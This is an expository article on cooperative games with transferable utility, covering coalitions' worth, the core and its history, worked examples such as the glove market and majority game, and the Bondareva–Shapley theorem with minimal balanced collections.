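# Cooperative games with transferable utility: beneficial deviations, stable outcomes and the core

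## Coalitions, their worth and the sharing of gains

A cooperative game with transferable utility is a mathematical model of people, firms or states that can earn more together than apart and must decide how to divide the earnings. It consists of a list of participants and, for every group of them, a number giving the total that the group could secure without the others. Game theorists use such models to study how partners might split a profit, how towns might share the cost of a waterworks, and how much power a small party holds in a parliament. Much of the theory concerns stability, meaning whether the total can be divided so that no group would do better on its own.

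The subject goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Kalai (2007) notes in *Games in Coalitional Form* that the book introduced both a theory of how individuals choose their strategies and a theory of which groups form and how they share the proceeds. The second theory begins with three players, any two of whom can gain by combining against the third. Each partner in a pair has to consider that the other could leave and join the third player. A player who stands to receive most of the gain may therefore do well to compensate the partner to keep the pair together. The way a coalition shares its gains thus depends partly on the other coalitions its members could form.

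### What each coalition is worth

Let N = {1, 2, …, n} be the set of players. A coalition is any non-empty subset S of N, so a single player is a coalition, and N itself is called the grand coalition. The characteristic function v assigns to each coalition S a number v(S), its worth, which is the total that S can secure for its members. By convention, v(∅) = 0. The number of worths to specify grows from seven with three players to more than a million with twenty.

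The worth is usually a benefit, though the same definitions work for costs. In Kalai's example, three municipalities need water purification plants. Building alone, they would pay 20, 30 and 50 million dollars. The first and second could share a plant for 40 million, the first and third for 60 million, and the second and third for 80 million, while a single plant for all three would also cost 80 million. This becomes a game about gains if the worth of a coalition is what its members save by building jointly. The first municipality and either of the others would together save 10 million, the second and third would save nothing, and all three would save 20 million. The municipalities have to agree on how to divide that 20 million.

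A more abstract example, used again below, has three players who each earn nothing alone. The pairs earn different amounts, and the total for all three, written M, takes one of three values.

| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| {1}, {2} or {3} | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 50 |
| {1, 3} | 40 |
| {2, 3} | 30 |
| {1, 2, 3} | M = 54, 70 or 90 |

Player 1 is the most useful partner and player 3 the least. Adding player 3 to the pair {1, 2} raises the coalition's worth by only 4 when M = 54, but by 40 when M = 90.

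Most of the theory assumes that v is superadditive: whenever two coalitions S and T have no member in common,

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

Under this condition, two separate groups are worth at least as much merged as apart. The usual argument is that the merged group could always carry on as two separate groups. The example satisfies the condition for all three values of M. When two single players merge, their total worth rises from 0 + 0 to 50, 40 or 30, depending on the pair. When a pair takes in the remaining player, M must be at least 50 + 0, 40 + 0 or 30 + 0, so any M of at least 50 is enough.

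The argument for superadditivity depends on certain conditions. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Coalitional Game Theory*, justify it for coalitions that do not interfere with one another. Shubik, in a dictionary entry titled *Cooperative Games*, calls it reasonable in a world without transaction costs. If a large team spends much of its time in meetings, it may well earn less than two small teams would together.

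Writing down v can be informative before anyone applies a theory of division to it. Kalai describes a parliament in which a law needs 50 votes and three parties have 12, 38 and 49. No party can pass a law alone, but any two can, since even the two smallest have 50 votes together. Let v assign worth 1 to a coalition that can pass a law and 0 to any other. The three parties then have identical positions in the game, even though the largest looks dominant.

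### Dividing the total

In a superadditive game, splitting the players into separate groups never yields more than v(N), so v(N) is the natural sum to divide. A payoff vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists what each player receives, and x(S) is the total received by the members of S. The vector is feasible if x(N) is at most v(N), and efficient if the two are equal. It is individually rational if every player i receives at least v({i}), the amount i could earn alone. An imputation is a payoff vector that is both efficient and individually rational.

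In the example with M = 70, each player alone earns 0, so the imputations are exactly the ways of dividing 70 into three nonnegative shares. The vector (30, 25, 15) is an imputation. The vector (20, 20, 20) is not, because its shares add up to only 60. The vector (45, 35, −10) does add up to 70, but it is not an imputation either, because player 3 would get less than the 0 they earn alone.

For three players who earn nothing alone, Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, draw the possible divisions of v(N) as an equilateral triangle with height v(N). The distances from any point inside the triangle to its three sides add up to the height, so each point represents one division of the total. At a corner one player takes everything, and along a side one player gets nothing.

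Whether a division is an imputation depends only on what single players and the whole group can earn, not on what the coalitions in between can earn. With M = 70, the vector (0, 0, 70) is an imputation, even though players 1 and 2 could leave and earn 50 together. The core is roughly the set of imputations that no coalition can improve on by leaving in this way.

### Transferable utility and its limits

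A single number can describe a coalition's prospects only if the members can divide it as they please and the division does not change the total. Von Neumann and Morgenstern met these conditions by assuming that all participants want money, that money is divisible and freely transferable, and that it is identical in quantity to whatever satisfaction each participant seeks. They described their standpoint on utility as "mainly opportunistic" because they wanted to work on a different problem.

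Kaneko and Wooders separate two assumptions that the phrase "transferable utility" tends to run together. One is a rule of the game: players may make side payments, meaning transfers of money on top of whatever else the outcome gives them. The other is a condition on preferences. If x is an outcome and ξ is the money that player i gains or loses, then the player's utility has the form

Uᵢ(x, ξ) = uᵢ(x) + ξ.

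An extra dollar adds one unit of utility, whatever the outcome and however much money the player already has. The difference uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) is then the most that player i would pay to have x rather than y. When the utilities of a coalition's members are added up, payments among them cancel out, leaving the sum of the uᵢ(x). The coalition's worth is the largest such sum it can secure. Only money changes hands, and this definition doesn't require comparing one person's happiness with another's. Aumann's *Final Remarks* justifies speaking of a coalition's worth on the same grounds, that payoffs are in money and utility is linear in money.

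Real people's utility is probably not linear in money over large amounts, and when it isn't, a payment may not transfer utility one for one. Suppose that each player's utility is the square root of their wealth in dollars, and that a poor player has 100 dollars and a rich one has 10,000. If the rich player gives the poor player 21 dollars, the poor player's utility rises from 10 to 11, while the rich player's falls by only about 0.1.

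The two players can still have a well-defined total. If all they share is a fixed sum of cash, and both prefer more cash to less, they can count in dollars and ignore the square roots. The difficulty arises when the outcome includes something other than cash. Suppose the two can open a park between their houses, which would add one unit to the utility of each. The poor player would pay at most 19 dollars for it and the rich player 199, or 218 together. But if the rich player first gives the poor one 300 dollars, those figures become 39 and about 196, or 235 together. The park's value to the pair therefore depends on who holds the money, so no single number v(S) describes what they can achieve. Economists call this dependence an income effect.

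Risk causes a similar difficulty. When outcomes are uncertain, Kaneko and Wooders also require players to be risk-neutral about money, which means they are indifferent between an even chance of two sums and the average of the two for certain. Someone who would rather have 40 dollars for sure than toss a coin for 100 or nothing is not risk-neutral. If a group includes such a person, the value of a risky venture to the group depends on who bears the risk.

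The usual defence of the linear form is that it is a good approximation when transfers are small relative to the players' incomes. That seems fair for business partners splitting a modest profit, but much less so when one side stakes everything it has. Kalai adds that players need enough funds to make the transfers. Kaneko and Wooders note that they may not have enough in large games, where a proposed division may require a player to pay more than their whole budget.

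Side payments can also be impossible or illegal, even when everyone values money in the same linear way. Kaneko and Wooders give the example of three voters who choose between two policies by majority. The first policy is worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2 and nothing to voter 3, while the second is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the others. If voters may pay one another, they can achieve the payoffs (5, 5, 10) by adopting the first policy and having voters 1 and 2 each pay 5 to voter 3. If vote-buying is illegal, only (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15) are possible.

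Such situations call for a game with non-transferable utility (NTU), in which each coalition S has a set V(S) of payoff vectors it can achieve for its members, instead of a single number. A game with transferable utility (TU) is the special case in which V(S) contains every vector whose entries add up to at most v(S).

Treating v(S) as a definite number is a further simplification, since partners often do not know in advance what a joint venture will earn. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, survey models in which a coalition's worth is random, and describe the literature on such games as relatively small and not well known.

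### Strategies and binding agreements

Non-cooperative game theory, the other branch, starts from what individuals do. A strategy specifies a move for every situation in which a player might have to make one. A strategy profile assigns one strategy to each player. It is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, if no player can do better by changing strategy while all the others keep theirs.

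The number 50 for players 1 and 2 might arise, for example, from a game in which each decides whether to work or to idle. If both work, each gets 25. If only one works, the idler gets 30 and the worker loses 5. If neither works, both get 0. Each player gains 5 by idling, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to idle. A promise to work would not change this, because each would gain by breaking it.

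A cooperative model nevertheless assigns this pair a worth of 50, on the assumption that the two can make a binding agreement to work and will keep it. The model contains no court, deposit or reputation that would hold them to it. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) distinguishes non-cooperative theory, in which the actors are individual players who can reach only self-enforcing agreements, from cooperative theory, in which the actors are coalitions. Cooperative theory takes as given that a coalition can form and that certain payoffs are available to it.

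Self-enforcing agreements sometimes exist, especially when the players meet repeatedly, but they can leave the division of gains undetermined. Kalai imagines a seller who chooses the quality of an item each day and a buyer who decides, without knowing the quality, whether to buy it at a fixed price. In a single sale, the seller gains most from delivering the worst quality. If the two deal with each other every day, observe what happened before and care enough about the future, a Nash equilibrium can produce a wide range of average payoffs, from those that favour the seller to those that favour the buyer. The equilibrium condition does not determine which of these payoffs the pair should choose, and Kalai offers this as one of the situations that belong to the coalitional approach.

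Describing a game only by v leaves out detail. Shubik compares two small games that differ only in whether the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. This difference greatly affects how one should play, but both games have the same coalitional form, in which each player alone can secure 0 and the two together 12. Serrano defends the abstraction by arguing that non-cooperative predictions can be highly sensitive to such details, so conclusions that do not depend on them are useful. The description also assumes that outsiders cannot stop a coalition from obtaining its worth. This is easy to accept for three towns building waterworks, but harder for three firms selling in the same market, where the profit of any two depends on the price the third sets.

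## Beneficial deviations and the definition of the core

Suppose the three players who can earn 50, 40 and 30 in pairs, and 70 together, agree to take 20, 25 and 25. Players 1 and 2 then receive 45 between them, although they could earn 50 without player 3. If they leave and take 22.50 and 27.50, both gain. A coalition has a beneficial deviation if it can make all its members strictly better off in this way. The core is the set of feasible outcomes at which no coalition has a beneficial deviation.

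### When a coalition can gain by leaving

Let x be the payoff vector that the players currently receive. A coalition S has a beneficial deviation if its members can divide its worth into amounts yᵢ, with a total y(S) of at most v(S), such that yᵢ > xᵢ for every i in S. Checking this directly would mean searching through all the ways of dividing v(S). With transferable utility a single comparison is enough, because S has a beneficial deviation exactly when

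v(S) > x(S).

To see why, suppose first that every member of S gets more under y than under x. Summing over the members gives y(S) > x(S). The coalition cannot distribute more than v(S), so v(S) ≥ y(S) > x(S).

Conversely, suppose that v(S) > x(S), and let e be the surplus v(S) − x(S). Let the coalition pay each member i the amount xᵢ + e/|S|, where |S| is the number of members. These payments add up to x(S) + e = v(S), so the coalition can make them, and each member gains e/|S|.

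An equal split is simplest, but players 1 and 2 in the example both gain from any division of their surplus of 5 that gives each of them something. Even if player 1 took all 5 and left player 2 no better off, player 1 could then give player 2 a cent and both would gain. So if a coalition can improve on x for some of its members without making any other member worse off, it can also do so for all of them. Without side payments this can fail, since one member's gain may be impossible to share.

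The difference v(S) − x(S) is the excess of S at x. Many writers say that a coalition with a positive excess "blocks" x. In *The Assignment Game I*, a study of markets in which each seller has one item and each buyer wants one, Shapley and Shubik call this usage misleading and prefer to say that the coalition can improve upon x. Such a coalition has a better option of its own, but this does not mean it can obstruct other people's plans.

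### The core conditions

The core is the set of payoff vectors x that satisfy

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

*Axiomatic characterizations of the core without consistency* (Béal, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) uses the definition in this form. The equation means that the players divide the whole of v(N). If they divided less, the grand coalition would have a beneficial deviation, since it could share out the remainder. The equation and the inequalities for single players together make every vector in the core an imputation. The inequalities for larger coalitions rule out the remaining deviations.

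If two payoff vectors are in the core, so is any weighted average of them. Each coalition receives at least its worth under both vectors, and therefore under the average. Strass (2026), in the lecture *Cooperative Games: Definition and the Core*, gives this argument to show that the core is a convex set, which means it cannot consist of separate pieces.

For the example with M = 70, the conditions are

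x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 70,

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 50, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 40, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 30,

and no player may receive less than 0. Players 1 and 2 must get at least 50 of the 70, so at most 20 remains for player 3. In the same way, player 2 can get at most 70 − 40 = 30, and player 1 at most 70 − 30 = 40. Each limit equals the amount by which the player's arrival raises the worth of the other two.

The three limits add up to 90, which is 20 more than the players have to divide. Each core vector is therefore obtained from (40, 30, 20) by subtracting a total of 20, split among the players in any proportions. Subtracting it all from one player gives (20, 30, 20), (40, 10, 20) or (40, 30, 0), and the core is the triangle with these corners. Player 1 gets between 20 and 40, player 2 between 10 and 30, and player 3 between 0 and 20. In the picture that represents all imputations as an equilateral triangle of height 70, the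 core is an upside-down triangle of height 20 and covers about 8% of the area.

The vector (30, 25, 15) is in the core. An equal split is not, because it would give each player about 23.33, which is more than player 3's limit. Players 1 and 2 would together receive about 46.67, less than the 50 they can get on their own.

The core can also contain a single vector. In *The Core*, lecture notes from the Université Paris-Dauphine, players 1 and 2 can earn 90 together, players 1 and 3 can earn 80, players 2 and 3 can earn 70, and all three can earn 120. Each player can receive at most 120 minus what the other two can earn as a pair, which gives limits of 50, 40 and 30. These limits add up to 120, so if one player received less, another would have to exceed their limit. The only core vector is therefore (50, 40, 30).

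### The glove market

Player 1 owns a left glove, and players 2 and 3 each own a right glove. A matched pair is worth 1 and an unmatched glove is worth nothing. Thus v({1, 2}) = v({1, 3}) = v(N) = 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. Apartsin and Holzman (2003), in *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games*, describe this as a traditional classroom example.

Players 1 and 2 must together receive at least 1, and there is only 1 to divide, so player 3 gets nothing. Likewise, players 1 and 3 must together receive at least 1, so player 2 gets nothing. The only remaining allocation is (1, 0, 0). It satisfies all the conditions, so it is the only allocation in the core.

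This result comes from competition between the owners of right gloves. If players 1 and 2 agree on half each, player 3 can offer to accept a quarter, which leaves player 1 with three quarters. Player 2 can then offer to accept an eighth. As long as a right glove sells for a positive price, the owner left out has a reason to undercut it.

*The Solutions of a Symmetric Market Game* (Shapley, 1958) analyses the general case, in which any number of sellers face any number of buyers and each matched pair gains 1. With equal numbers on the two sides, the core contains every division that gives each seller the same amount p and each buyer 1 − p, for any p from 0 to 1. If one side has even one extra trader, the only division left in the core gives that side nothing. Strass has 100 makers of left shoes and 101 makers of right shoes, and a pair sells for 10 dollars. In the core, each left-shoe maker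 receives 10 dollars and each right-shoe maker 0. If two more makers of left shoes arrived, the right-shoe makers would receive everything instead. Lecture notes from the University of Palermo describe this kind of reversal as unsatisfactory.

Apartsin and Holzman give a respectable economic case for the zero. In a competitive market of this type, any prices that balance supply and demand include a price of zero for a good in oversupply. When every trader holds one unit of one good, the core and the competitive outcomes coincide. The core therefore seems a reasonable prediction for hundreds of anonymous traders who cannot easily organise, though real markets probably don't jump so sharply from one extreme to the other.

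It is less convincing for three people who can talk to one another. Players 2 and 3 could agree to withhold both gloves unless player 1 pays for them, and then share the proceeds. If they could commit to acting as one seller, the game would have only two players, and every split of the 1 would be in its core. The original conditions don't reflect this threat, because the coalition {2, 3} is worth 0 on its own and so requires only that x₂ + x₃ be at least 0.

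Apartsin and Holzman also discuss an example with which the game theorist Michael Maschler questioned the zero on other grounds. Two traders own two left gloves each, and three traders own one right glove each. Left gloves outnumber right ones by four to three, and the only core vector is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). But if one of the left-glove traders stays at home, the others have only two left gloves and can make two pairs instead of three. The group loses 1 without this trader, who is therefore unlikely to settle for nothing. This objection does not apply in the market with one left and two right gloves, since either right-glove owner can stay at home without reducing what the other two traders can earn.

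### A game in which every split fails

In the three-player majority game, any two players, or all three together, can obtain a total of 1, and a player alone gets 0. A parliament with parties of 12, 38 and 49 votes is an example.

Any division of the 1 among the three players gives a positive amount xᵢ to at least one player i. The other two then receive 1 − xᵢ between them but could get 1 by leaving, a surplus of xᵢ. Every split therefore gives some pair a beneficial deviation, so the core is empty. An equal split, for example, gives each pair a surplus of one third.

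Adding the conditions leads to the same conclusion. The three pairs require x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1. Each player's payoff appears twice in the sum, so 2x(N) ≥ 3, and the players would need a total of at least 1.5 to satisfy every pair. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem uses sums of this kind to give a general test for whether the core is nonempty.

Strass extends the example to a group of people who want to play chess, where each pair that plays receives 1 dollar. With an odd number of people, one has no partner. If any person receives a positive amount, the others can all pair up without that person and keep all the money, so the core is again empty. With an even number of at least four, the only core vector gives everyone 50 cents. The core therefore becomes empty when a fifth person joins a group of four, and nonempty again when a sixth joins.

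Serrano interprets an empty core as strong instability, since some coalition can improve on any proposal to the grand coalition. This doesn't mean that the players will keep rearranging themselves forever. If players 1 and 2 leave an equal three-way split and take half each, player 3 can tempt player 1 away with an offer of 0.6. Player 2 might foresee this and prefer not to leave. Under the core conditions, the first deviation is an objection whether or not the new pair would last. Several other solution concepts differ from the core on this point.

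### Domination between imputations

The older definition compares complete divisions of v(N). An imputation y dominates an imputation x through a coalition S if every member of S receives more in y (yᵢ > xᵢ for all i in S) and S can provide those payoffs from its own worth (y(S) ≤ v(S)). Shapley's 1958 paper defines the core as the set of imputations that no other imputation dominates.

This definition also requires y to be an imputation, so y must give each outsider at least what that player could earn alone, and the payments must sum to v(N). A coalition that could earn more by leaving may therefore not be part of any domination, because no imputation gives its members that gain.

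Llerena and Rafels, in *The set of undominated imputations and the core*, use a three-player game to show the difference between the two sets. Players 1 and 2 earn 0 alone and player 3 earns 1. The pair {1, 2} is worth 2, each of the other pairs is worth 1, and the grand coalition is worth 2. The core is empty because players 1 and 2 must together receive at least 2 and player 3 at least 1, but only 2 is available. In the imputation (½, ½, 1), players 1 and 2 together receive 1 and could earn 2 by leaving. But every imputation gives player 3 at least 1 of the available 2, so none gives the pair more than 1 in total, and no imputation dominates (½, ½, 1). The undominated imputations form the segment from (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1).

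Llerena and Rafels call the set of undominated imputations the D-core. It always contains the core. The two sets coincide whenever

v(S) + Σ v({i}) ≤ v(N) for every S,

where the sum runs over the players outside S. The reason is that if v(S) > x(S), the members of S can share out v(S) so that all of them gain, and v(N) − v(S) is still enough to give every outsider what they could earn alone. Any money left over can go to the outsiders too. The result is an imputation that dominates x. Superadditive games always satisfy the condition, because merging S with the outsiders one at a time never reduces the total. For most of the games in this literature, it therefore makes no difference which definition one uses.

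### Players who settle into separate coalitions

In the example from Llerena and Rafels, the three players earn 2 if they all work together, but a total of 3 if players 1 and 2 form a pair and player 3 works alone. It is therefore odd to require the group of three. In games of this kind, an outcome consists of a partition of the players into coalitions, which specifies who works with whom, and a payoff vector x that divides each coalition's worth exactly among its members. The core with coalition structures, or CS-core, is the set of outcomes that satisfy x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, including those whose members come from different coalitions in the partition.

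In the example, the players can split into {1, 2} and {3}. Player 3 then gets 1, and players 1 and 2 can divide their 2 in any way that gives neither a negative amount. Player 3's payoff is enough to satisfy the conditions for the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3}, because each pair is worth only 1. All these outcomes are stable, although the ordinary core is empty.

*The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games* (2015) relates the CS-core to the ordinary core through a second game, the superadditive cover. This game assigns to each coalition S the largest total, v*(S), that its members could earn by splitting into subgroups. In the example, v*(N) is 3, while v(N) is 2.

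The payoff vectors in the CS-core are exactly the core vectors of v*. In a CS-core outcome, every subgroup of a coalition S receives at least its worth, so S receives at least v*(S). All the players together receive what their partition earns, which is at most v*(N), so they receive exactly v*(N). Conversely, take a core vector of v* and a partition that earns v*(N). Each coalition in the partition receives at least its worth, and the total payoff equals the total worth, so each receives exactly its worth.

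A stable partition must therefore earn the largest total available to the players. Under any partition that earns less, some coalition can gain by reorganising. In a superadditive game, v* and v are the same, so considering separate coalitions adds no new stable payoffs.

### From Edgeworth to Gillies and Shapley

Francis Ysidro Edgeworth described the idea in *Mathematical Psychics* in 1881, more than sixty years before the theory of cooperative games. Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing “Edgeworth Market Games”*, explains that Edgeworth started with two traders who barter, each owning all of one good. Edgeworth's contract curve is the set of distributions at which no further exchange could benefit both traders and neither is worse off than without trade. He used the broader term "final settlements" for agreements that no group of traders would want to renegotiate. Serrano notes that Edgeworth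 intended them as an alternative to the usual theory of market prices.

Game theorists arrived at the same idea at Princeton in the early 1950s while working on the solutions that von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed, now called stable sets. Donald Gillies studied these sets and their intersection in his 1953 mathematics dissertation. Every stable set contains the core, so the core arose naturally in this work. In lectures at Princeton in the autumn of 1953, Lloyd Shapley treated the core as a solution in its own right.

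Martin Shubik, an economics student in the same circle, believed for years that Shapley had first suggested this. According to Gordon, Shapley recalled instead that the idea came up in their conversations when Shubik, the only one in the group expected to know some economics, remarked that the set of undominated imputations had already appeared in Edgeworth's work. In his 1959 paper "Edgeworth Market Games", Shubik showed that the contract curve is the core of a market game.

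Sources still disagree about who deserves credit for the modern definition of the core. The American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007* (2007) says that Shapley and Gillies usually share the credit. Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions*, finds the modern core in a research note that Shapley wrote in 1952 and in Gillies's dissertation. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley was the first to define it, but dates the definition to 1955. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as defining the core, since one can study a set of imputations without proposing it as a solution concept.

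### Selection, fairness and bargaining

When the core contains many vectors, the definition gives no way to choose between them, and they can differ widely. Kalai's three municipalities can save 20 million dollars together but nothing without the first, and both (20, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 10) satisfy all the core conditions. The first municipality might therefore pay nothing for the plant, or the full 20 million that its own plant would have cost.

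In other games the core allows only a narrow range of outcomes. Shapley and Shubik analyse a horse market invented by the nineteenth-century economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in which eight owners face ten buyers. Five horses change hands for a combined gain of 57 dollars. In the core all five sell at the same price, which lies between 21 and 21.50 dollars, so the sellers' combined gain varies by at most 2.50 dollars.

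Stability doesn't imply fairness either. In another example from Université Paris-Dauphine, two players can each earn 5 alone and 20 together. Their positions are identical, but the core contains (15, 5) as well as (10, 10). Stability and fairness can differ even more in the glove market, where the core gives the owners of right gloves nothing, though fairness might well favour giving them something.

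Shapley and Shubik identify a form of bargaining power that the core misses. In the horse market, the lower limit on the price is 21 dollars because one buyer, who ends up without a horse, is willing to pay that much. If this buyer went home, the limit would fall to 20 dollars, so the sellers have a reason to pay the buyer to stay. Yet every core vector gives this buyer nothing. Shapley and Shubik conclude that the core is not a really satisfactory basis for a theory of bargaining, because it depends on what coalitions can do for themselves and leaves out what they can prevent.

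The definition also doesn't describe how players reach a core vector, but other work provides some procedures. Serrano describes a model by Perry and Reny in which any player may propose a coalition and a division of its worth at any moment. If all members of the coalition accept, they take their shares and leave, and the remaining players continue. When the game and all the smaller games within it have non-empty cores, a class of self-enforcing outcomes of this procedure coincides with the core.

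Kóczy considers a sequence of deviations instead, and proves that if the core is non-empty, the players can get from any imputation to some core vector within a fixed maximum number of steps. The result does not show that players will take such a path. It also requires that a coalition be able to deviate when at least one member gains and none loses. In the glove market, the right-glove owners, players 2 and 3, receive 0 at the only core vector, (1, 0, 0), so neither can be better off there than at any other imputation, and player 1 cannot earn anything alone. If every member of a deviating coalition had to gain, the right-glove owners could keep undercutting each other by ever smaller amounts without reaching the core.

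## When a stable division exists: the Bondareva–Shapley theorem

The three-player majority game has an empty core because satisfying every pair requires a total of at least 1.5, and there is only 1 to divide. The same test works for every game. One finds the smallest total payment that gives every coalition at least its worth, then checks whether v(N) is at least that large.

### The cheapest way to satisfy every coalition

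Leaving v(N) aside for the moment, the problem is to

minimise x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S other than N.

This is a linear programme, a problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum under linear conditions. Let K be the smallest total. If K is at most v(N), the players can make payments that total K and give any remainder to one of them, which produces a core vector. If K is more than v(N), every division of v(N) leaves some coalition with less than its worth. The core is therefore nonempty exactly when K ≤ v(N).

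In the example where the pairs earn 50, 40 and 30, the payments (30, 20, 10) give each pair exactly its worth and total 60. No smaller total is enough, because adding the conditions for the three pairs counts every player twice, so 2x(N) ≥ 120 and x(N) ≥ 60. Hence K = 60, and the core is empty when M = 54 and nonempty when M = 70 or 90. At M = 60 it would contain only (30, 20, 10).

### Duality and the theorem

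The last step multiplied the condition for each pair by one half and added up the results. Other weights give other lower bounds on K. Let λ(S) ≥ 0 be the weight on coalition S, and suppose that for every player i the weights of the coalitions containing i add up to 1. Such weights are called balanced. Each xᵢ then enters the weighted sum with a total weight of 1, so

x(N) = Σ λ(S)x(S) ≥ Σ λ(S)v(S).

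Any payments that satisfy every coalition must therefore cost at least Σ λ(S)v(S). The search for the best such bound is a second linear programme, the dual of the first:

maximise Σ λ(S)v(S) subject to Σ λ(S) = 1 for every player i, with λ(S) ≥ 0,

where the sum in the condition runs over the coalitions that contain i. According to the duality theorem of linear programming, the largest lower bound is equal to K.

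To prove this case, let x be a payment vector with total K, and call a coalition tight if it receives exactly its worth under x. Suppose there were no balanced weights that used only tight coalitions. Then, by a standard result in geometry, we could change the payments in a direction that lowers the total without reducing what any tight coalition receives. The other coalitions receive more than their worth, so a small enough change would still leave them with at least their worth. The new payments would total less than K, which is impossible. Balanced weights on tight coalitions must therefore exist, and they give Σ λ(S)v(S) = Σ λ(S)x(S) = x(N) = K.

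A game is balanced if Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N) for all balanced weights. Since the largest value of the left-hand side is K, this gives the Bondareva–Shapley theorem: a TU game with finitely many players has a nonempty core if and only if it is balanced. Olga Bondareva published the result in Russian in 1963, and Shapley reached it independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967). The lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* derive it from the same pair of linear programmes.

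### Weights as working time

We can think of λ(S) as the fraction of working time that each member of S spends on the joint business of S. If a coalition earns in proportion to the time it operates, S earns λ(S)v(S). The condition on the weights means that every player works exactly full time. In a balanced game, no division of the players' time among smaller coalitions earns more than v(N).

A partition is the simplest case, in which each player spends all their time in one coalition. Superadditivity ensures that no partition earns more than v(N). Balancedness extends this to players who split their time, so a superadditive game can fail it and have an empty core. This happens in the example with M = 54, where the players could earn 60 by spending half their time with each partner.

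The players don't all have to work at the same time. If each has eight working hours, the three pairs can meet for four hours each, one pair after another, over a twelve-hour day. This interpretation assumes that a pair working half its usual time earns half its usual amount, which may be unrealistic for a business with high fixed costs. The theorem holds without this assumption, because its weights are only multipliers in a sum.

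### Games with three players

With three players, six collections of coalitions are enough for the test. The table gives their weights and what they yield in the example.

| Coalitions | Weight on each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 1 | 50 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 1 | 40 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 1 | 30 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | ½ | 60 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | M |

The last row adds no condition, since it only compares M with itself. Superadditivity guarantees the conditions in the first four. A superadditive three-player game therefore has a nonempty core exactly when the worths of its pairs add up to at most 2v(N). With M = 54, they add up to 120 and 2v(N) is only 108, so the core is empty. The players need 60 in total, so an outside subsidy of 6 would be enough to make a stable division possible.

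Suppose the three players are interchangeable: each earns 0 alone, each pair earns a, and all three together earn 1. Giving each pair a weight of one half yields 3a/2, which cannot exceed 1 if the core is nonempty, so a must be at most 2/3. When a ≤ 2/3, an equal split gives every pair 2/3 and is therefore in the core. When 2/3 < a ≤ 1, the game is superadditive but its core is empty, as in the majority game, where a = 1.

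The same reasoning works for any number of interchangeable players. If some division is in the core, so is every division obtained by rearranging its shares among the players. The average of all these divisions is the equal split, which is also in the core because the core is convex. The core is therefore nonempty exactly when no smaller coalition earns more per head than the grand coalition. With five chess players, for instance, a pair earns 50 cents per head but the whole group earns only 40, so the core is empty.

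### Minimal balanced collections

There are infinitely many balanced weights, but only finitely many need to be tested. A collection of coalitions is balanced if some balanced weights are positive on exactly those coalitions. It is minimal if no smaller collection within it is balanced. *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) proves that a minimal collection has only one set of balanced weights and contains at most n coalitions.

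For example, with three players one could put a weight of one third on each single player and each pair. Each player's weights add up to 1, but the collection is not minimal. Its weights are a mixture of two sets from the table, two thirds from the pairs and one third from the single players. Its total is the same mixture of their totals, ⅔ × 60 + ⅓ × 0 = 40, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two.

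This works in general. If a balanced collection contains a smaller balanced collection, its weights are an average of the smaller collection's weights and those of another balanced collection that also leaves out at least one of the original coalitions. Repeating this step on every collection that is not minimal eventually leaves only minimal ones. If all minimal balanced collections pass the test, every balanced collection does.

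Only the trivial collection {N} can still be dropped from the list. *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024) describes the minimal balanced collections as the smallest set of collections for which the theorem holds. For every collection other than {N}, some game fails its test and passes all the rest. The example with M = 54 fails only the test for the three pairs.

The number of minimal balanced collections grows quickly with the number of players. Including {N}, there are 6 for three players and 42 for four. *On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,292 for five players, about 200,000 for six and more than 132 million for seven.

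For large n, the number is approximately 2^(n² − n + 1)/n!. Bludov and Zuev proved this, as did Garcia-Segador and colleagues independently. One can write a collection of n coalitions as a square table of zeros and ones, with a row for each player and a column for each coalition. There are 2^(n²) such tables, and for large n almost all of them determine a unique set of weights, none of them zero, though some may be negative. Replacing a coalition by the players outside it changes the signs of some weights. Of the 2ⁿ tables that such replacements produce, exactly two have only positive weights. The formula therefore divides 2^(n²) by 2ⁿ⁻¹, and also by n! because the order of the coalitions doesn't matter. The approximation is poor for small games, and at seven players it is about thirteen times too high. But a separate lower bound by Bludov and Zuev gives more than 3.6 billion collections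 for eight players.

### Listing the collections

In 1965, Bezalel Peleg described a way to build the list of minimal balanced collections one player at a time. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter turned his method into a computer program in *Core stability and other applications of minimal balanced collections* (2022). The program takes each minimal balanced collection for the existing players and chooses some of its coalitions for a new player to join. The next step depends on how much of the new player's time these coalitions use.

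Suppose that four players a, b, c and d have the collection {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, c, d}, with weights ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅔. Player a spends a third of the time with each of the others, who spend the remaining two thirds together. A fifth player, e, can enter in several ways:

- If e joins {a, b} and {b, c, d}, the weights add up to 1 and the new collection is complete.
- If e joins only {b, c, d}, a third of e's time is left over, and the program adds the coalition {e} with weight ⅓.
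- If e joins {a, b} and {a, c}, the remaining third can go to {b, c, d}. The program splits this coalition into two, one with e and one without, each with weight ⅓.

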